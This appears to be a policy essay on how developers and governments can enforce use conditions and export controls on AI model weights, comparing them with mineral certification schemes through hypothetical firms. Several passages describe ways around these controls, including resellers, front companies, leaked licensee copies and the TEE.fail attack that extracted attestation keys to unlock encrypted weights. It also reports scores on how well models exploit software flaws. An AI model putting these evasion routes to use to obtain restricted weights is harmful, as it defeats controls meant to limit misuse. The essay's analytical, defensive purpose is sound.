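Suppose Damson runs a data centre in Japan. It bought its chips from a local dealer two years ago and now wants to rent 1,000 H200s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. Damson needs a US permit, although it never dealt with Nvidia or BIS. A host that was already serving such customers when BIS published the rule must get a permit within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

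To comply, Damson has to know who owns each large customer, directly and indirectly, and how much computing power that customer uses across linked sites. It also has to look behind resellers, because the rule covers indirect access. It mostly does not have to know what customers do with the chips, except when a customer runs a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks posts for a social media feed, because those systems need no permit.

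This makes the rule easier to enforce than a typical use condition. The rule is meant to stop China from training advanced models with military uses, but it depends on ownership and quantity. A host can check both from company records and its own bills, without having to recognise military training. However, the rule also applies to Chinese companies with harmless projects, unless BIS grants a permit.

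BIS also has stronger leverage than Alder. Both can threaten to withhold the next product, but Damson could replace Alder-1 with another model, while it would struggle to replace American chips.

Ownership checks also have weak points. After BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad could buy chips without a permit. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI firms may have used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy them this way. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 permit requirement still applied to these subsidiaries wherever they were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, describes a CBS News report that Nvidia was still selling its most advanced chips to companies that were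 American on paper but under Chinese control. A test based on headquarters could miss these companies, which is presumably why BIS also wants hosts to check who controls a company.

It is too early to say whether the rule works. BIS issued it without first consulting the public (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

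### Published files and borders

US export regulations generally do not cover published information or software. BIS could try to end that exception for model weights, but it would face a constitutional challenge. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a case about a professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are harder to defend as speech because nobody wrote them. The lack of a human author, which weakens a developer's copyright claim, might therefore also help a government defend restrictions on publication.

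A restriction would apply only to future releases, and thousands of people already have copies of today's open models. Developers in other countries would also keep publishing. Moonshot, for example, releases Kimi from China, so an American rule about American weights would not affect it.

A government can apply its law to foreigners, but it needs some way to make them comply. The EU can threaten to restrict access to its market, and the United States can threaten to restrict the supply of chips. BIS has also warned countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule to expect import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Most governments can make no comparable threat. Other governments can also retaliate. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).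 A host with business in both countries could face penalties from one for obeying the other.

A permit system's strictness also depends on the officials who run it. Kenyon notes that the United States approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

Disclosure duties cost everyone less and are easier to pass into law, but they leave the recipient to decide whether to act. Section 1502 did too. Customers and journalists could read those reports, however, whereas Article 53 documents go only to other firms.

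### Should hosts answer for their customers?

Neither the AI Act nor the November rule makes a host generally responsible for what its customers do. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's hub is the provider, so Birch is not. The EU's Digital Services Act shields companies that store content for others if they didn't know it was illegal and remove it promptly once they find out. It also bars governments from making them monitor everything they store.

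One argument for going further is that fines would change hosts' incentives. Suspending Fir costs Damson a paying customer, but a fine for failing to suspend it would cost Damson money too. A legal duty would also apply to every host in the country, so a customer suspended by one host could not move to a laxer one, as suspended Rwandan exporters did by changing tagging schemes. The largest models also need so much hardware that regulating a fairly small number of hosts could cover much of their use. Supporters of the November rule make a narrower version of this argument. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP in the US House of Representatives, said that China had exploited such loopholes for years.

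The strongest objection is that hosts often can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a host that risks a fine for guessing wrong will refuse anyone who looks doubtful. Buyers of Congolese tin did this when they left the whole region instead of checking each mine. Damson would also have to read and keep requests that its customers now expect it to delete, including medical and legal ones. Small hosts would find the work hardest. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, even the abandoned 2025 rules put a significant burden on data centres, and those rules covered where chips went and who used them, not the content of requests.

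The objection is strong against holding Damson liable for every harmful use, but much weaker against requiring Damson to identify its large customers, keep basic records and act on credible complaints. Banks do something similar to prevent money laundering. These duties would not uncover Fir by themselves, but if a journalist or an employee exposed Fir, Damson could no longer keep serving it and claim ignorance.

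Either kind of duty would also make self-hosting more attractive to the people it targets, at least for models as small as Muse Glimmer.

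## Which lessons from diamonds and minerals apply to model weights?

Mineral schemes check where a good came from, whereas a use condition limits what someone does with it later. By the time coltan reaches a smelter, a militia has either taxed it or not, and nothing a phone maker does afterwards can change that, so an honest check at the smelter would hold for everyone who buys the metal. Fir may first think of using Alder-1 to pick targets after the model has reached Damson, so even an honest check on Cedar or Damson can't establish what Fir will do.

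Another difference is that buyers drove much of the compliance in the mineral schemes. Phone makers asked for audited tantalum because they worried about their reputation, so suppliers had to produce papers or risk losing the sale. In Alder's chain, the customer is Fir, which wants the forbidden use and has no reason to reject a model that arrives without Alder's terms. A licensor that bans particular uses therefore can't count on buyers to press for compliance.

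Credit and payment terms are an exception because they do concern origin. Whether a product must display "Kimi K3" depends on which model it uses, much as the EU's treatment of a diamond depends on which country it came from. The lessons from minerals should apply best to these terms. Firms still have less reason than smugglers to hide origin, because a smuggler's ore would be unsaleable if its origin were known, while a firm that hides its base model mostly wants to look original. The firm can admit the truth with little harm to itself, as Cursor did.

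### Copies and leaks

Even leaky controls on minerals can reduce what an armed group earns, as diamond certification may have done. Smugglers have to carry every tonne of ore across the border, and each trip costs money and gives officials another chance to stop it. Model weights can be copied for almost nothing, so preventing most leaks achieves little if one leak puts a copy online where anyone can download it.

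The risk therefore grows with the number of people who hold the file. Suppose Alder licenses its weights privately and each licensee has a 1% chance of leaking them in any year. With five licensees over three years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. With 50 licensees it is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. The 1% is invented. Llama and Miqu did leak, but nobody has published how many private licences did not lead to a leak.

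When officials seize a parcel of diamonds, those stones leave the market, but a takedown removes only one copy of a model. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that a developer is also less able to update a model's safeguards after people have downloaded it.

Models, unlike tin, go out of date, which partly makes up for this. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and announced a much stronger successor in October. Hosts therefore keep needing newer models from developers, but Fir can keep using an old model for as long as the model picks out targets well enough.

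### What smelting destroys

Smelter auditors work from paperwork because smelting erases the evidence of where ore came from. Fine-tuning and quantising usually leave enough of the original weights for a provenance test to detect, so Alder can check a model however many intermediaries it has passed through. It can often do so without permission. Rwanda could refuse the analytical fingerprint for ore because its officials controlled access to the bags, but Elm sells answers to anyone who pays, so it would struggle to stop Alder from sending it test prompts.

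This is the clearest advantage that weights have over minerals. If a laboratory could tell Rubaya tantalum from Rwandan tantalum after smelting, a false tag would protect a smuggler only until someone tested the metal. Distillation is the closest equivalent to smelting, since the new model may contain none of the old weights. But the advantage only helps establish where a model came from, not how Fir uses Alder-1.

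### Hosts are a weaker choke point than smelters

Newly mined tantalum has to pass through a smelter because capacitor makers can't use raw ore, but Fir needs a host only if it can't run the model itself.

For the very largest models, that is a real obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte file, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, so quantising it to 4 bits would save very little. Holding the file in memory takes at least 12 Nvidia H200 chips. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news digest from DeepLearning.AI, describes the model as accessible mainly to organisations with a lot of hardware, though some developers report running it on clusters of consumer graphics cards. When the weights came out, Willison found seven hosts offering K3 through the reseller OpenRouter. A developer could monitor that many hosts, and the number is about the same as the eight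 smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan.

Like smelters, however, each host would see only part of the trade. A smelter's assessors can pass ore from a mine that has sold several times what it could produce, because they see only one buyer's share. Fir could similarly divide its photographs among several hosts, each of which would see a small, ordinary customer. A reseller that sends requests to whichever host is available would divide them this way even if nobody intended it. The remedy for minerals is for someone to add up the records of all the buyers, and here someone would have to do the same for all the hosts. Competing hosts that promise their customers privacy would probably resist that even more than smelters do.

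### Who pays for the checks, and who gains from cheating

Like the buyers' associations behind ITSCI, Damson has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from Fir and would have to pay the staff who might catch Fir.

A developer can acquire the same conflict by taking a share of its hosts' revenue. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) reports that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three companies' clouds. The talks were at an early stage in August. At that rate, Moonshot would receive up to $300,000 a year from a customer who spent $1 million a year on K3. It would then have a strong reason to pursue hosts that don't pay, and a reason not to look too closely at how paying customers use the model.

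Intermediaries have less reason to cheat in a model's chain than in a mineral's. Tagged ore can be sold to smelters that would refuse it untagged, so miners, traders, exporters and even officials can profit from a false tag. Cedar earns nothing extra by dropping Alder's terms and probably does it out of habit or ignorance. Reminders and better defaults on hubs might therefore fix a lot of licence drift, since few people would bother to fight them, though they would never have been enough to stop false tagging in Rwanda.

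But intermediaries don't profit from keeping the terms either. A certified mine can sell its ore for more, whereas a copy of Alder-1 with its licence attached is worth no more than a copy without it. A cautious buyer may even see the terms as a drawback. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* quotes Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, calling the use restrictions in custom licences "difficult to interpret", and recommends a legal review of any such licence before a company deploys the model.

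Companies can easily avoid that review by choosing a model without restrictions, just as electronics companies once avoided ore from all of central Africa instead of checking each mine. That boycott mostly hurt miners, whereas avoiding restricted models hurts the developers who wrote the restrictions and gives them a reason to stop writing them.

Rival schemes make restrictions easier to avoid. Rwandan exporters suspended by ITSCI could join Better Mining, but they still had to satisfy some tagging scheme. Elm could switch from Damson to another host in an afternoon. Fir could also switch from Alder-1 to a model with no ban, just as armed groups moved from tantalum to gold.

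### How much would get through?

Simple arithmetic shows why a rule that works well at each step can still work badly overall. There are four links between Alder and Fir. If each one passes on the condition with probability 0.9, the condition reaches Fir with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

For the condition to reach Fir 95% of the time, each link would have to pass it on almost 99% of the time. In the tracing study with the higher figure, applications kept the category of a restricted model's licence in about 4% of cases. If one link performs like that and the other three pass the condition on 90% of the time, it reaches Fir about 3% of the time. These estimates assume that links fail independently, which may be wrong. If they fail for the same reason, such as a hub's upload form, the condition could survive more often than estimated, because a chain that keeps it once may be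 more likely to keep it again.

Even a condition that reaches Fir does nothing by itself to stop Fir. Hosts can stop people, so suppose 100 people want to break a condition, 80 of them use hosts, and the hosts stop 95% of those. The hosts stop 76. The other 24 succeed, 20 of them because they never used a host. Now suppose that half of the 80 respond to the checks by moving to their own hardware. The number stopped is

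100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 38

| Share that hosts stop | Share of hosted violators who move away | Stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 76 |
| 99% | None | 79 |
| 95% | A quarter | 57 |
| 95% | Half | 38 |
| 99% | Half | 40 |
| 50% | A tenth | 36 |

Better detection barely helps once many people have moved. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% stops three more people if nobody moves and about two more if half do. Cutting the share that moves from a half to a quarter stops 19 more. In the last row, hosts that catch only half of violators, but annoy so few that only a tenth move away, do nearly as well as very strict hosts that drive half of them away.

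All of these inputs are invented. There seems to be no published figure for how many would-be violators use hosts, what share of them the hosts stop, or how many would move if the checks got stricter. The 95% is probably too high for target selection, which a host would struggle to recognise. The estimate that about a quarter of the apparent fall in central Africa's mineral exports was rerouted ore suggests that displacement can be large, but it describes traders with ore to sell, not people choosing where to run a model.

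The table also leaves out that someone who gives up a hosted model as large as K3 will usually have to use a smaller one. If half of the 40 who moved then failed to do what they wanted, the checks would have prevented 58 violations instead of 38. But the people who move first are probably the most skilled and determined, so a simple count may overstate how much harm the checks prevent.

### Six ways to enforce a condition

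Developers can do more than rely on licence terms. For each of six designs, the table gives a recent example and the easiest way Fir could still get the model.

| Design | Recent example | Fir's easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Public licence alone | Kimi K3's licence (2026) | Download the file |
| Named licensees who may not redistribute | Mistral Medium 3 on customers' own servers (2025) | Wait for one licensee to leak it |
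| Approved hosts only | Moonshot's talks with large US clouds (2026) | Buy through a reseller or a front company |
| Certified intermediaries | Moonshot's "certified inference partners" (2026) | Use an uncertified host |
| Signed records of derivation | OpenSSF Model Signing 1.0 (2025) | Use an unsigned copy |
| Hardware that runs only encrypted weights | Google's Gemini in customers' data centres (2025) | Become a customer and hide the purpose |

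Public licences resemble the declarations on diamond invoices because each firm passes on a promise that nobody checks. The licences work mainly on large, visible companies and for terms that outsiders can check.

Some developers seem to have given up on restricting downstream use. Moonshot AI lets anyone who receives K3 redistribute and sublicense it. Version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence, which the Linux Foundation released in May 2026, has no obligations beyond attribution, according to TechTarget. Nvidia has adopted it in place of its own custom terms. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation thinks Nvidia wanted a simple licence to avoid answering questions from everyone who uses its models. Restrictions have not disappeared, though. Stephen O'Grady of the research firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026. Of the 40 whose weights were not closed, he classed 20 as "open weights" and 20 as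 "weights available", the category that may come with use restrictions.

**Named licensees** give a developer a signed contract with every holder, a trade secret to protect and the chance to mark each copy. Mistral launched Medium 3 in May 2025 without publishing its weights, but let business customers run it on their own servers. If Fir lied to get a licence, Alder could at least sue Fir. Judging by the leak calculation, this design works much better with a few dozen careful customers than with thousands. A leak also does more damage than a smuggled parcel, because it can end the arrangement for that model.

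**Approved hosts** come closest to the smelter model. The K3 licence requires a separate agreement only from hosts with more than $20 million in revenue, which leaves a gap like the one created by the minimum size in the EU's ban on Russian diamonds. A group of small hosts could serve many customers without Moonshot's approval. Interconnected notes that anyone with enough computing power can run K3 without dealing with Moonshot.

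To close these gaps, a developer has to give the weights only to approved hosts, as Anthropic does with Claude. Users then lose most of what they value in open weights, including the ability to run a model privately and modify it. Hosts might still not look for misuse. The eight smelters of Rwandan coltan all passed their audits, and approving a host reveals even less about its customers than an audit reveals about a smelter's ore.

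**Certified intermediaries** are a looser version, in which a developer or outside body checks hosts against a standard. The K3 licence exempts customers of "certified inference partners" from its payment and credit terms but does not specify what a partner must do to be certified.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of public tests released with Kimi K2.6 that check whether a host is running the model accurately. Moonshot publishes its own service's scores, such as 98.4 on a set of competition mathematics problems and 91.0 on a test of reading text in images. A host that scores much lower may have set the model up badly or compressed it too far.

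The verifier examines a host's answers instead of its paperwork, which is an improvement on the mineral audits. But it checks only the quality of the host's service, not whom the host serves. To check use conditions in a similar way, testers could pose as customers, request something the licence forbids, and see whether the host refuses or closes the account. Global Witness did much the same when its researchers posed as traders from Rubaya, and it learned things the audits had missed. There seems to be no such programme for hosts of open-weight models.

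### Signed records and encrypted weights

A signed record of derivation would replace Cedar's blank metadata and be harder to forge. To sign a model, the publisher computes a short code, called a hash, from each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. If anyone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the one on the list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing project in April 2025, and Nvidia signs models in its own catalogue.

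A signature of this kind proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. A derivation record would add a signed statement that Cedar made its file by fine-tuning Alder-1 under Alder's licence. Damson could then follow the signatures back to Alder. *Atlas* (2025), a prototype from Intel researchers, goes further by recording the steps of training as they happen and using protected hardware to make the records harder to fake.

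These records fix one fault in mineral tags. A smuggler can refill a tagged bag, but a signature matches only one exact file. Cedar could still fine-tune Alder-1, sign the result and claim to have trained it from scratch. A provenance test could expose that lie, so signing and provenance testing work better together than alone.

Cedar could also sign nothing. Most models have no derivation record today, so Damson learns nothing from a missing one. That would change only if large hubs and hosts refused unsigned uploads, or at least displayed a warning. The Kimberley Process got its power in the same way, because nearly every trading country refused uncertified stones. One hub could start alone, although uploaders who disliked the rule might go elsewhere. Signed records would also help in court, since a host that had seen Alder's terms in a record could no longer claim ignorance of them.

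Developers can control access to the model itself by encrypting its weights, so that the customer receives a file it can't read. When the customer starts the model, the chip sends cryptographic evidence of which software it is running, a step called attestation. If the software is on the developer's approved list, a key server releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory. In 2025, Google began offering Gemini this way to organisations that want to run it in their own data centres, using Nvidia chips that support this process.

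Of the six designs, only this one gives the developer something like a recall for a file the customer already has. If the licence ends, the developer can refuse to release the key again, and the customer's copy becomes useless the next time the system needs the key. Alder could also require approved software that filters requests. Alder would not learn from the key server or the filter whether Fir was counting trees or choosing targets, but if a journalist exposed Fir, Alder could cut off its access, an option no mineral scheme ever had.

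Encryption's weak point is physical access, because the person Alder is trying to control owns the building that houses the processors. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack on protected processors from Intel and AMD. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to read data passing between the processor and its memory, and extracted the keys used for attestation. The attack also defeated the protections on Nvidia's chips. Manufacturers can improve their designs, but one successful attack could produce an unlocked copy of the weights that anyone could share. Encryption is therefore better suited to customers who have a lot to lose, such as banks, than to those who might want to attack it.

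Encryption also can't help a developer who wants to let anyone download and modify a model. It makes the model more like a hosted service that runs in the customer's building.

### Removing the skill before release

The six designs all try to control people who have the model or want access to it, but in October 2026 Moonshot AI tried changing the model instead. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. With more of this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot AI traced this to security-related text in its general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding material.

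It then measured the effect with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for Moonshot's earlier model and an open model from DeepSeek.

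| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. K3 was already strong for an open model. In July, the US standards agency NIST scored it at 32% on a different exploit test, ahead of the previous best open-weight model.

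Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista quotes it, and it says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By that measure, the removal worked. An attacker who could already download DeepSeek's model would have gained almost five percentage points from the full version of K3.1 Pro and gains nothing from the released version, at least on this test. But the removal could do only limited good, because the attacker still has DeepSeek's model.

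Moonshot may have had other reasons. Baptista reports that a week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for comment, but a developer that publishes its weights worldwide would have good reason to avoid falling under such a rule.

The main advantage of removing a skill from a model is that the limit stays in every copy of the file. Cedar can't remove the limit by putting an MIT label on its version, and it applies equally to a careless host, a reseller with stolen accounts and someone working alone on their own hardware. In the earlier arithmetic, the links no longer matter, and moving off hosts no longer helps users avoid the limit.

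Someone can still try to train the skill back in. The best public evidence on this comes from a different subject, dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text on that subject out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models given safeguards only after the main training. However, they could still use dangerous information when a person or a search tool put it in the prompt.

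Hacking skill may be harder to remove from a model than knowledge of biology. A model can be good at ordinary programming without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous, but exploiting a flaw draws on the same understanding of code as fixing one. That is probably why Moonshot's removal lowered the model's score by fewer than ten points. Removing more of the skill would probably have damaged the coding ability that most people want K3.1 Pro for. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for instance by finding flaws in old software that nobody has reviewed for years. Removing a skill takes it away from defenders too, whereas a use condition can permit defence and forbid attack.

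Many license conditions don't correspond to a skill that can be removed separately. Fir uses the same ability to find vehicles in aerial photographs as it does to find trees for a forester, so Alder could not remove one use without removing the other. Nor could Alder train a model to work only for companies with fewer than 700 million users. Removing skills is best suited to a few dangerous and fairly distinct abilities. It is most useful for models small enough to run at home, where a host has no chance to object.
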